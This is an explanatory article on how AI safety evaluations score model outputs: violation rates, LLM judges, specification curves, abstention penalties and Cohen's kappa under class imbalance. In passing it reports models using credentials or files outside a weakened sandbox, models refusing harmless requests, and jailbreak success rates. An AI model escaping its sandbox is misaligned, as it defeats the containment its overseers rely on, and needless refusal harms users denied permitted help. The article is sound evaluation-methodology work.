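# Pre-specified scoring rules and chance-corrected metrics in AI safety evaluations

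## How a safety evaluation turns model outputs into a verdict

A safety evaluation tests how often, or how readily, an AI model does something people don't want it to do, such as explaining how to make a weapon, helping with a fraud, or breaking out of the restricted computer environment it works in. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Those decisions usually require a number and a threshold to compare it with, but a model produces text or actions on a computer. To turn these outputs into a number, testers have to choose what counts as harmful, who or what does the scoring, and how to handle responses that fit no category.

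Two kinds of methods address the ways these choices can mislead. With pre-specified scoring rules, testers decide how to score responses before they see any results, ideally in a pre-registration, a time-stamped record of the plan. Chance-corrected metrics, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, measure how well two raters agree after accounting for the agreement expected by chance.

### From test item to verdict

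Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot helps with crime. She starts with a set of test items, which are requests the model should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a phishing website. She sends each item to the model, perhaps several times, and records the responses. Each response then gets a label, most simply 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The sum of the labels divided by the number of responses is the violation rate. Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, report a similar measure called the attack success rate. Finally, she compares the violation rate with a decision threshold, the value at which a stated conclusion or action follows. For example, a developer might release the model if the rate is below 1% and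 train it further if the rate is higher.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice*, uses "trial" for a single attempt at a test item and "scoring settings" for whatever determines how items are scored. The guide is written mainly for capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave, but its terms also work for tests of behaviour. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides an evaluation into a dataset of labelled samples, a "solver" that obtains the model's output, and a "scorer" that assesses it.

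The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, for example, puts hazardous prompts to a chat system and uses a combination of safety-classifying models to decide which responses violate its standard. The share of violating responses then determines which of five grades the system receives. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses, while the other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, "Fair" more than 1.5 times and "Poor" more than three times. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference is a composite of the two best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference violated the standard in 4% of its responses, a system at 5% would earn "Good" and one at 7% would earn "Fair". Readers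 therefore can't estimate a system's violation rate from the grade "Good" without knowing the reference's rate.

The last step, turning a score into a verdict, often requires judgment. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on running influence campaigns, the score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both are fair reasons to distrust a test, but they would be more convincing if the company had named them before it had the score. The executive summary that reports the result does not say whether it did. Writing about a later model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi made a related complaint about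 estimates that fall near a limit. Anthropic had a threshold of a twofold speed-up in its AI research, and the estimate he cites was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He argued that nobody could rule out that the threshold had been reached, given that interval.

### Ways of labelling a response

When every item has a known right answer, a program can label each response by extracting the answer and comparing it with a key, a method called answer extraction. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* includes a scorer for prompts that tell the model to finish with "ANSWER:" and a letter. On a multiple-choice question about handling a toxin, for example, the program might extract "C" and check whether C is correct. If it finds no answer in the required form, it marks the response incorrect, which counts as zero. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that knows the answer but doesn't give it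 in that form will therefore look safer than it is.

Keyword matching is cruder still. The program searches the response for a string such as "I can't help with that" and counts a match as a refusal. Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit includes a scorer of this kind that looks for keywords connected with turning anthrax into a weapon. The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores meaning. It can count a response as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if it then supplies the requested phishing page, and it may flag a history of anthrax attacks as harmful. The International Network mentions keyword matching for refusals as a supplement to people reading transcripts, which seems the right use for it.

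Most requests like the phishing one have no answer key, so a judge has to read the response. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish the "annotator", who labels the test set before the model sees it, from the "evaluator", who assesses the model's output. An evaluator is necessary when no prior annotation exists and no formula captures the criterion. Increasingly, the evaluator is another language model, which receives the request, the response and a criterion, such as "the response contains steps that a reader could follow to build a working phishing page", and returns a label. A longer set of criteria with defined levels is called a rubric. Carro and colleagues advise against using an evaluator from the same family as the model under test, since language models tend to favour their own output.

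Language-model judges are attractive because they save time and money. RAND, the American research organisation, tested several automatic graders on four open-ended benchmarks, one of them a safety test. Its best single-rubric grader did as well as a small pilot group of nonexperts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. This is good evidence for replacing nonexperts, but weaker evidence for replacing a chemist or a fraud investigator, whose judgement hard cases require.

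The remaining option is a human rater, who labels each response by hand using written guidelines. For example, the rater would label a response harmful if it gives a usable template for the page, but not if it only explains how to recognise such pages. Human raters are slow and sometimes disagree, but testers generally treat careful human labels as the closest thing to the truth and check the other methods against them.

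### What a scoring rule covers

Here, a "scoring rule" is the procedure for labelling and counting responses, including how to treat refusals, abstentions and unreadable answers. In statistics, the term usually means a formula for grading probability forecasts, such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A scoring rule in the statistical sense is "proper" if forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs.

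Counting the labels deserves as much attention as assigning them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical tasks, published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One set included the answers of a second model that takes over when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The two sets differ because they follow different scoring rules, not because either is a mistake.

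The number of responses sampled per request can also change the verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method in effect succeeded on a request if any of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the second had only one response per request. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference in the number of responses sampled.

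### Checking the judge: the two-by-two table

The judge is the program, language model or person that labels the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a function J that takes a response and returns 0 or 1. They also define an "oracle" function s, which returns the correct label under a precise definition of harm. Testers want the labels s would give but generally have only those from J. They can approximate s on a sample by collecting reference labels, usually from people, and then count how often the judge matches them. The International Network recommends checking any automated scoring this way on a representative sample.

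The count gives a table with four cells. In an example with 1,000 responses, the reference labels mark 50 as harmful and 950 as harmless. Judge B flags 40 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 38 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful by reference label | Harmless by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B flags | 40 (true positives) | 38 (false positives) | 78 |
| Judge B passes | 10 (false negatives) | 912 (true negatives) | 922 |
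| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come straight from the table:

- Prevalence is the true share of harmful responses, 50 / 1,000 = 5.0%. It describes the responses, not the judge.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, 40 / 50 = 80%. Machine-learning papers often call it the true positive rate.
- Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge passes, 912 / 950 = 96%. One minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 4%.
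- Accuracy is the share of all responses that the judge labels correctly, (40 + 912) / 1,000 = 95.2%.

By comparison, Judge A calls every response safe without reading any. It misses all 50 harmful responses and gets all 950 harmless ones right. Its sensitivity is zero, its specificity is 100%, and its accuracy is 95.0%.

So accuracy separates a judge that finds four harmful responses in five from one that finds none by two responses in a thousand. Judge B gains 40 by its catches and loses 38 by its false alarms. With 41 false alarms it would have come out behind Judge A. The reason is visible when accuracy is written in terms of the other quantities:

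accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

When 5% of responses are harmful, specificity counts nineteen times as much as sensitivity toward accuracy. If half were harmful, the two would count equally, and Judge B would score 88% against Judge A's 50%, even though Judge B's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

Prevalences near 5% are fairly common. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and counted how often its models used credentials or files placed outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. The older Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. As models become safer, accuracy depends less on whether a judge can recognise harm.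 A judge that called every run safe would have been right 61% of the time on Mythos 5, and the same judge would have been right 96.9% of the time on Mythos 5.2. At the 0.1% rate that MLCommons requires for "Excellent", it would be right 99.9% of the time.

Balanced data do not fully solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each give harmful responses exactly half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet on average the judge labels 46% of the first system's responses harmful and 60% of the second's. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, against 90% and 70% on the second. The judge makes the same number of errors on each, but more of its errors on the second are false alarms. The example is artificial, but their paper also cites a real case in which judges often mistook one safe behaviour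 of Claude 2.1 for harm and seldom made that error on other models.

A judge's agreement with people on one set of responses may also fail to carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that language-model judges generally agree very well with people on the fixed test sets that developers use to validate them. Its audit, which used 6,442 human-verified samples, found that standard judges significantly overestimated how often adversarial attacks succeeded. A reported rise in attack success may only mean that the new attack is better at producing responses the judge gets wrong.

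In the running example, the true violation rate is 5.0%, but Judge A's labels would give a rate of zero and Judge B's a rate of 7.8%. With a threshold of 6%, the model should pass but would fail under Judge B, and with a threshold of 4%, it should fail but would pass under Judge A. Readers of such a figure need to know whether it soundly measures the model's behavior, given the judge and the mix of responses it labeled, and whether the testers fixed the calculation and the threshold before they saw the results.

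## How the scoring of single responses changes the result

The calculations so far took each response's label as given, but testers choose the rule that produces the label, and for most tests several rules are defensible. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much this choice matters. He set out to test whether safety scores hold up when a model works inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times and combines the results, but much of what he found concerned scoring.

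He tested the February 2026 versions of six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The test items came in four sets. BBQ (800 items) tests for social stereotypes and TruthfulQA (817) for common misconceptions. The third set, 500 opinion questions, tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. The last 500 items come from XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, so a model can fail by refusing too little or too much.

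Each model received each item four times, once directly and once inside each of three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The second has a copy of the model criticise the draft answer. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and merges the replies. Of the 62,808 responses, Gringras excluded 2,696, most of them because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro, and scored the remaining 60,112. A program extracted the chosen letter from responses to the three multiple-choice benchmarks, about 81% of the total, and a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the rest.

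Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of the direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The first two differences are within the 2 points that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce looked like a real loss of safety until he checked what the separate calls had received.

### The same question with and without answer options

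Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of which started from a question with lettered options. The options reached none of the 150 first sub-questions, 3 of the 148 second ones and 5 of the 125 third ones. The calls that answered the sub-questions were therefore almost always answering an open-ended question, and usually only the final call had the options. Gringras then reran 200 items with the options restored to every call. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. The change recovered between 40% and 66% of the loss for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none of it for Llama 4. Because the new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, the recovery may not come from the options alone.

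This led him to a separate experiment on the question format itself. He gave five of the models (all but Gemini) 220 items in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version, and ran each version once directly and once through a scaffold that passed the whole question to every call. The 4,400 responses gave these shares of safe or correct answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
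|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The gaps differ in direction as well as size, so no fixed correction would turn a multiple-choice score into an open-ended one. They also differ between models. On the 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 2.9 points higher in the open-ended version than in the multiple-choice one, and Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher. As a result, GPT-5.2 appeared less sycophantic in the multiple-choice version (57.1% to 42.1%) and Opus 4.6 appeared less sycophantic in the open-ended one (75.0% to 60.0%).

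The experiment can't show that the models behave better without options, because the scorer changed along with the format. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from a lenient judge. Gringras had a language model audit 30 of the open-ended BBQ responses, and it found no lenient labels. This is fairly weak reassurance, and he names a blinded human rescoring as the stronger check. On MMLU, the open-ended version scored lower, which is evidence against a judge that is lenient everywhere. But each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so a judge could still be lenient on sycophancy alone.

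### Keyword matching against a language-model judge

For refusals, Gringras scored the same 11,622 responses in two ways. An earlier version of his paper used keyword matching on XSTest and OR-Bench, which departed from his registered plan, and he later rescored the responses with the judge he had registered. The two scorers agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. He then compared the results of the two scorers on five exploratory findings, which he had not planned in advance.

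| Exploratory finding | Keyword matching | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in needless refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| "Agreement collapse" | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| "Boundary softening" in DeepSeek | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Sub-questions whose answers leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| How models divide refusals between sub-questions and the final answer | three distinct types | distinct types on clear-cut requests only |

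Only the first finding held up. Gringras counts the next two as reversals, though a drop of 28.6 points that becomes zero has disappeared rather than reversed. The leak rate fell from 160 of 407 cases to 18. His explanation is that scaffolds make models write out long reasoning, which the keyword method mistook for partial compliance. This plausibly explains why the error grew under the scaffolds and so looked like an effect of them.

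The judge is also open to question. Opus 4.6, as a second judge, gave the same label on 94.7% of the 3,451 rows that Gringras could compare. When GPT-5.2 rescored 50 responses from each benchmark, its agreement with the original labels was much lower on XSTest and OR-Bench (kappa 0.49) than on BBQ (0.93) and TruthfulQA (0.95). All of these checks compare one model with another. A few hundred human labels on the refusal items would have shown how far to trust the second column.

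### Answers that the program cannot read

Answer extraction involves little judgement, but someone still has to decide how to score a response in which the program finds no letter. Gringras counted such responses as unsafe in his main analysis and also reported the results without them. ReAct made Gemini 3 Pro 1.6 points less safe when these responses were counted as unsafe, and 0.6 points safer when they were left out.

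Let u be the share of unreadable answers and s the share of safe answers among the readable ones. The first rule gives a score of (1 − u) × s, and the second gives s. For Gemini queried directly, u was 1.0% and s was 94.4%, so the first rule gives 93.5%. Under ReAct, u was 3.4% and s was 95.0%, so it gives 91.8%. ReAct slightly raised s but more than tripled u. The rules differed more for Opus 4.6 under map-reduce, where 5.7% of answers were unreadable and the loss was 14.7 points by the first rule and 10.7 by the second.

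The better rule depends on what the score is for. A company that runs the scaffold in a product has to deal with unreadable answers, so counting them as failures makes sense, although "unsafe" is a strong word for a formatting problem. Leaving them out comes closer to measuring the model's own tendencies, but only if the unreadable answers would have been safe about as often as the others. Gemini's multiple-choice answers were limited to 1,024 output tokens when run through OpenRouter, and 3.0% of them were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through Google's own two services. The first rule therefore probably recorded some answers as unsafe because the limit had cut them off.

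The program's rule for finding the answer letter also changed scores. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and mention several options before it answers. It scored 93.0% on one run of BBQ items when Gringras's program took the last valid letter in the response, and 76.7% without that rule. In a side test of commercial agent software, a program he had written more hastily accepted any capital letter standing alone, so it read the pronoun "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as an answer. This produced a 48-point gap between two products on factual questions, and fixing the bug reduced it to 15. He found the bug by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

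### Running every combination of choices

Analysts can publish the result under many scoring rules instead of defending a single one. To make a specification curve, the analyst lists the defensible choices, runs the analysis once for every combination and plots the results in order of size. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on one combination.

Gringras's main curve varies the benchmarks (all four, without the sycophancy items, or without XSTest and OR-Bench), the models (all six, without DeepSeek, or without Opus), and the treatment of unreadable answers (counted as unsafe or dropped). For each of the 18 combinations, he calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a safe response under the scaffold divided by the odds under direct use, so a value below 1 means safe responses were less likely under the scaffold. For map-reduce, the ratios ran from 0.51 to 0.73 with a median of 0.62,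 and all were statistically significant. He included the option to leave out Opus because he had built most of his software with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. Without Opus, the map-reduce drop is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

A second, exploratory curve varies nine choices over five models and has 384 combinations. Of these, 256 include map-reduce. The ratio was below 1 in 249 of them, and in 233 the harm was significant. So the map-reduce result is robust to these choices, at least as a statement about benchmark scores. The critic scaffold is another matter. Gringras's main analysis found that it lowered safety by a small but significant 0.8 points, and yet in 74.2% of the combinations in the larger curve it improved safety significantly. A researcher who ran a single analysis could honestly have reported either. (Picking one of them after seeing the results is a further problem.)

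A curve covers only the choices its author decides to vary. Gringras had listed 29 beforehand and varied at most nine. The curve did not reveal the bug with the pronoun "I". The 18 combinations in the main curve all use the same judge and question formats, although changing these had moved some of his results by more than 20 points.

### Whether a flag must give the right reason

Testing a judge also requires a scoring rule, because a judge can object to a bad answer for the wrong reason, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as catching the fault. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied judges that read an answer citing a document and decide whether the document was still in force on a given date. The judge returns a list of findings, each of which names a document and gives a reason from a fixed list. In the faulty answers, a later document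 had already replaced the cited one.

Their first test used Indian regulations on rooftop solar power and 42 faulty answers. The judges saw both the old and the new version of each rule. When any finding counted as a catch, the open model Qwen 2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and Google's Gemma 4 26B caught 76%. When the finding had to say that the cited rule was no longer in force, the same replies gave 33% for Qwen and 24% for Gemma, reversing the order of the two judges. Almost every finding named the correct clause, so the drop came from the reasons the judges gave. Under the stricter scoring, the larger Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 35 catches out of 42 to 4.

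Shah and colleagues had planned to require 95% agreement between the program that applied the strict rule and a person who applied the written rule by hand, but the two agreed on only 35 of 50 replies (70%). They reported the failure but kept the program because its label followed from the written rule in every disagreement. Ten of the 15 disagreements were about whether a finding had the wrong clause or the wrong reason. Neither counts as a catch, so the catch rates may be more reliable than the 70% agreement suggests. The answer key also had problems. Reviewers reached a different outcome from the key on 18 of 60 candidate cases, which were dropped, and accepted only 23 of the 40 supposedly correct answers they checked. Shah and colleagues therefore call the test descriptive. It shows how far a scoring rule can move a catch rate, but very little about how good these judges are.

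The main study has a firmer basis because its reference labels come from the publisher's own record. It uses 48 replacements from the index of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The choice of rule hardly affected the catches. Given both texts, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43 under either rule. The rules did give different results on correct answers that cited the current document. Gemini raised some finding on 22 of these 48 answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma on 19 each, but none of the findings was about the document being out of date. Counting any finding would give these judges false alarm rates of around 40%, while counting only the relevant reasons gives zero. The loose rule, which had made judges look better in the first test, made them look worse in this one.

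A catch rate also means little unless the test includes correct answers that resemble the faults. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults. The researchers then changed only the date in the question so that the cited document was still in force, making the answers correct. The model still objected to 43 of the 48, because it was flagging old documents without comparing dates.

The information a judge receives alongside a response is also part of the scoring rule, because it can change the label even when the response stays the same. Shah and colleagues removed half of the replacements from an amendment record and gave the judges the relevant line, which then listed some replaced documents as in force. On the 24 affected faults, adding this line reduced Gemini's catches from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, Claude's from 17 to 9 and Gemma's from 13 to 0. With the line labelled as an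 unverified note, Gemini caught 18, GPT-5.5 24 and Claude 17, but Gemma only 2. The list of permitted reasons also mattered for one judge, Gemini. When the list included a reason for records that conflict with the texts, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, most of which it had previously passed without comment.

### Refusals

A model under test can also refuse to answer, which is correct for a harmful request and wrong for a harmless one. Gringras's items from XSTest and OR-Bench include 375 requests that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse. A model that refused everything would score 25%, and one that answered everything would score 75%, slightly more than the 74.5% that the six real models averaged when he queried them directly. The combined score is therefore close to useless as a measure of safety, and a tester needs separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests.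 The six models refused 30.9% of the harmless requests, which accounts for most of the points they lost.

In tests of capability, the question is instead how to score a refusal. Vals AI's two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5 differed in whether a refusal counted as a failure. A third option is to leave refused tasks out of the average, as *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. Its benchmark has 116 tasks in which a model ranks laboratory experiments by their outcome, and the paper reports results for 13 combinations of model, software and settings. Safety refusals cut short most of the runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, chiefly in chemistry, biology and medicine, so the averages for these two cover fewer tasks than the others'. The paper adds a second ranking that uses only the 28 tasks on which all 13 combinations have a score. The other 11 combinations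 all have scores on 94 tasks.

Both rankings have a drawback. The first compares the models on different sets of tasks. The second drops three quarters of the tasks, and those that remain lean towards subjects that the cautious models will discuss. Scoring refusals as zero would be worse here, because a random ranking also scores zero on average, so a model that refused a task would look the same as one that knew nothing about it. That confusion matters a great deal when assessing dangerous capabilities, because a refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it.

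### Abstentions and the penalty for wrong answers

An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer because it doesn't know. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, abstaining never scores higher than guessing, so the test rewards a model for making things up. Testers usually fix this by subtracting points for wrong answers. They pick a confidence level t between 0 and 1 and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

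Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering raises the expected score when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, and simplifying gives p > t. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining when it is below. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

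Consider two models that face 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B answers 50, gets 45 right and abstains on the rest. Their average scores per question are:

| t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

A ranks first on plain accuracy. The two models tie at t = 0.3, and B ranks first at higher values. Only the scoring has changed, and the choice of t reflects how much worse the tester considers a wrong answer than no answer. The tester should be able to justify that choice for the intended use.

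The rule can only influence a model's behaviour if the model knows about it. Adam Kalai and colleagues have proposed stating it in the prompt, in an equivalent form where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. (These are the scores above multiplied by 1 − t, plus t.) Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models follow the instruction. The main test used 1,000 short factual questions and 12 versions of four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from different stages of their training.

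With the threshold t stated as 0.75, all 12 models scored below zero on the penalty scale, between −1.08 and −0.23, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Moon then added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". On a subset of 500 questions, average abstention at t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. This rise does not by itself show that the models had become more cautious. A model that followed the rule should abstain more as t rises, but with the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

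Moon also looked at individual questions. A model with a fixed estimate of its own chances should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. On average, the models did this on 13.5% of the questions, and one did so on 40%. In another test, the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. However, some of the models seemed to give their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability.

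Eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern with the added line. These tests did not include the strongest commercial models. According to Moon, the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Testers can also set a penalty that doesn't match the threshold they state. Moon notes that an earlier preprint by Kalai and colleagues told models to answer only above 75% confidence but set the penalty at 2 points. The formula gives 3 points for that threshold, and a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

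A tester can instead have the model answer every question and then discard answers whose estimated chance of being right is below t. Moon tried this with the models' own estimates, corrected against questions with known answers. At t = 0.5, this method clearly beat the added line. But when Moon took the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set, the method did worse than the added line at t = 0.75. So it needs labelled examples that resemble the real test.

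All of these scores depend on what counts as an abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, read the whole reply and decided whether it attempted an answer. A simpler program looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. On 240 random replies, the language model matched human-checked labels 97.1% of the time and the program 83.8%. Under the stated rule, 12.7% of replies abstained in the first sentence, and the program missed another 7.7% that abstained only later or by implication. For one reasoning model in the study, the language model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

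## Cohen's kappa and what class imbalance does to it

Moon rated the two abstention graders by the share of human-checked labels each one matched. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but Judge A in the running example reaches 95.0% without reading any responses. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that a rater could reach by chance. They define chance in different ways, and the choice of definition affects the result most when one label is much more common than the other.

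### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice tests have the simplest correction. Suppose that each question has k options, and that a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and picks at random on the rest. On average its accuracy will be s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

On a four-option test, correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 25% into 0 and 62.5% into 0.5, and leaves 100% at 1. The correction matters when we compare a multiple-choice test with an open-ended one. Gringras's five models scored 85.4% on four-option MMLU questions and 76.2% on open-ended versions. The corrected multiple-choice score is 80.5%, so lucky guesses could explain about half of the 9.2-point gap. The models may gain more than that from the options, since they can often rule out one or two and guess among the rest.

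A judge that labels responses harmful or harmless also chooses between options, so a tester might set k = 2. For Judge A this gives (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.90, a very good score for a judge that does nothing. The formula assumes that a rater without knowledge flips a coin, whereas Judge A always gives the same answer, which happens to be right 19 times out of 20. (Some statisticians do use the two-option formula for raters, under the name PABAK.)

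### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed his coefficient in 1960. It replaces the coin flip with the frequencies at which the two raters actually use each label. Let x be the share of responses that the reference labels mark as harmful, and q the share that the judge flags. If the judge kept its flag rate but handed out its flags without regard to the content, the two would agree on "harmful" for a share xq of the responses and on "harmless" for a share (1 − x)(1 − q). Chance agreement is the sum:

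p_e = xq + (1 − x)(1 − q)

With p_o for the observed agreement,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that a judge could have achieved beyond chance.

Judge B flags 7.8% of the responses, and 5% are harmful. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.078 + 0.95 × 0.922, or 0.88. Observed agreement is 0.952, so kappa is about 0.072 / 0.120 = 0.60. Judge A never flags anything, so its chance agreement and observed agreement are both 0.95, and its kappa is 0. Its accuracy is only 0.2 percentage points lower than Judge B's.

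Chance agreement grows quickly as one label comes to dominate. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate it for two raters who label independently and give the positive label at the same rate as each other. Their expected agreement is 50% if both give the positive label half the time, 58% if they give it 70% of the time, and 82% if they give it 90% of the time.

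### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Scott's pi, which is five years older than kappa, has the same form but pools the two raters' label frequencies before calculating chance agreement. For Judge B, the pooled share of "harmful" labels is (5% + 7.8%) / 2 = 6.4%, so chance agreement is 0.064² + 0.936². Pi is almost the same as kappa here, and both round to 0.60. For Judge A, pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

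The difference arises because the raters disagree about how common harm is. Pi's chance agreement exceeds kappa's by (x − q)² / 2, so pi equals kappa when the judge flags as many responses as the reference labels do and is lower otherwise. Kappa measures agreement beyond what the raters' individual flagging rates would produce by chance. Pi treats the raters as interchangeable, so a difference in their rates lowers it. That arguably makes pi the stricter test for a judge meant to stand in for a person.

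Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to several raters and, despite its name, generalises Scott's pi. For each response, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If two out of three raters flag a response, one pair in three agrees. It averages these shares over all responses and compares the average with the agreement expected from the pooled label frequencies.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the pooled labels were shuffled among the responses. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on ordered scales it can count 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5. With two raters and two possible labels, it is Scott's pi with a small adjustment for sample size.

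Alpha and kappa are usually nearly equal for two raters and unordered labels, but they are not interchangeable, as papers often assume. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 language-model judges, describes them as identical in that setting. Yet in its own results for one benchmark, the small open model Qwen 3 8B has a kappa of 0.289 and an alpha of 0.257. Kappa can exceed alpha in this way when a judge uses the labels at different rates from the people it is compared with.

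### How kappa depends on prevalence

Kappa can be rewritten so that the judge's abilities and the make-up of the sample appear separately. Let Se be the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, so that Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1. The judge's flag rate is then

q = x·Se + (1 − x)(1 − Sp)

Responses that are harmful and flagged make up a share x·Se of the total, against xq expected by chance. The excess is x(Se − q), and putting in the expression for q turns this into x(1 − x)J. Harmless responses that the judge passes must exceed their chance level by the same amount, because the totals of the rows and columns stay the same. So observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by 2x(1 − x)J. The denominator, 1 − p_e, works out as x(1 − q) + q(1 − x), which gives

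kappa = 2x(1 − x)J / [x(1 − q) + q(1 − x)]

For Judge B, J is 0.80 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.76. In the table, Judge B's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and only the share of harmful responses varies.

| Harmful responses | Judge B flags | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.0% | 88.0% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 19.2% | 92.8% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 7.8% | 95.2% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
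| 1% | 4.8% | 95.8% | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 96.0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

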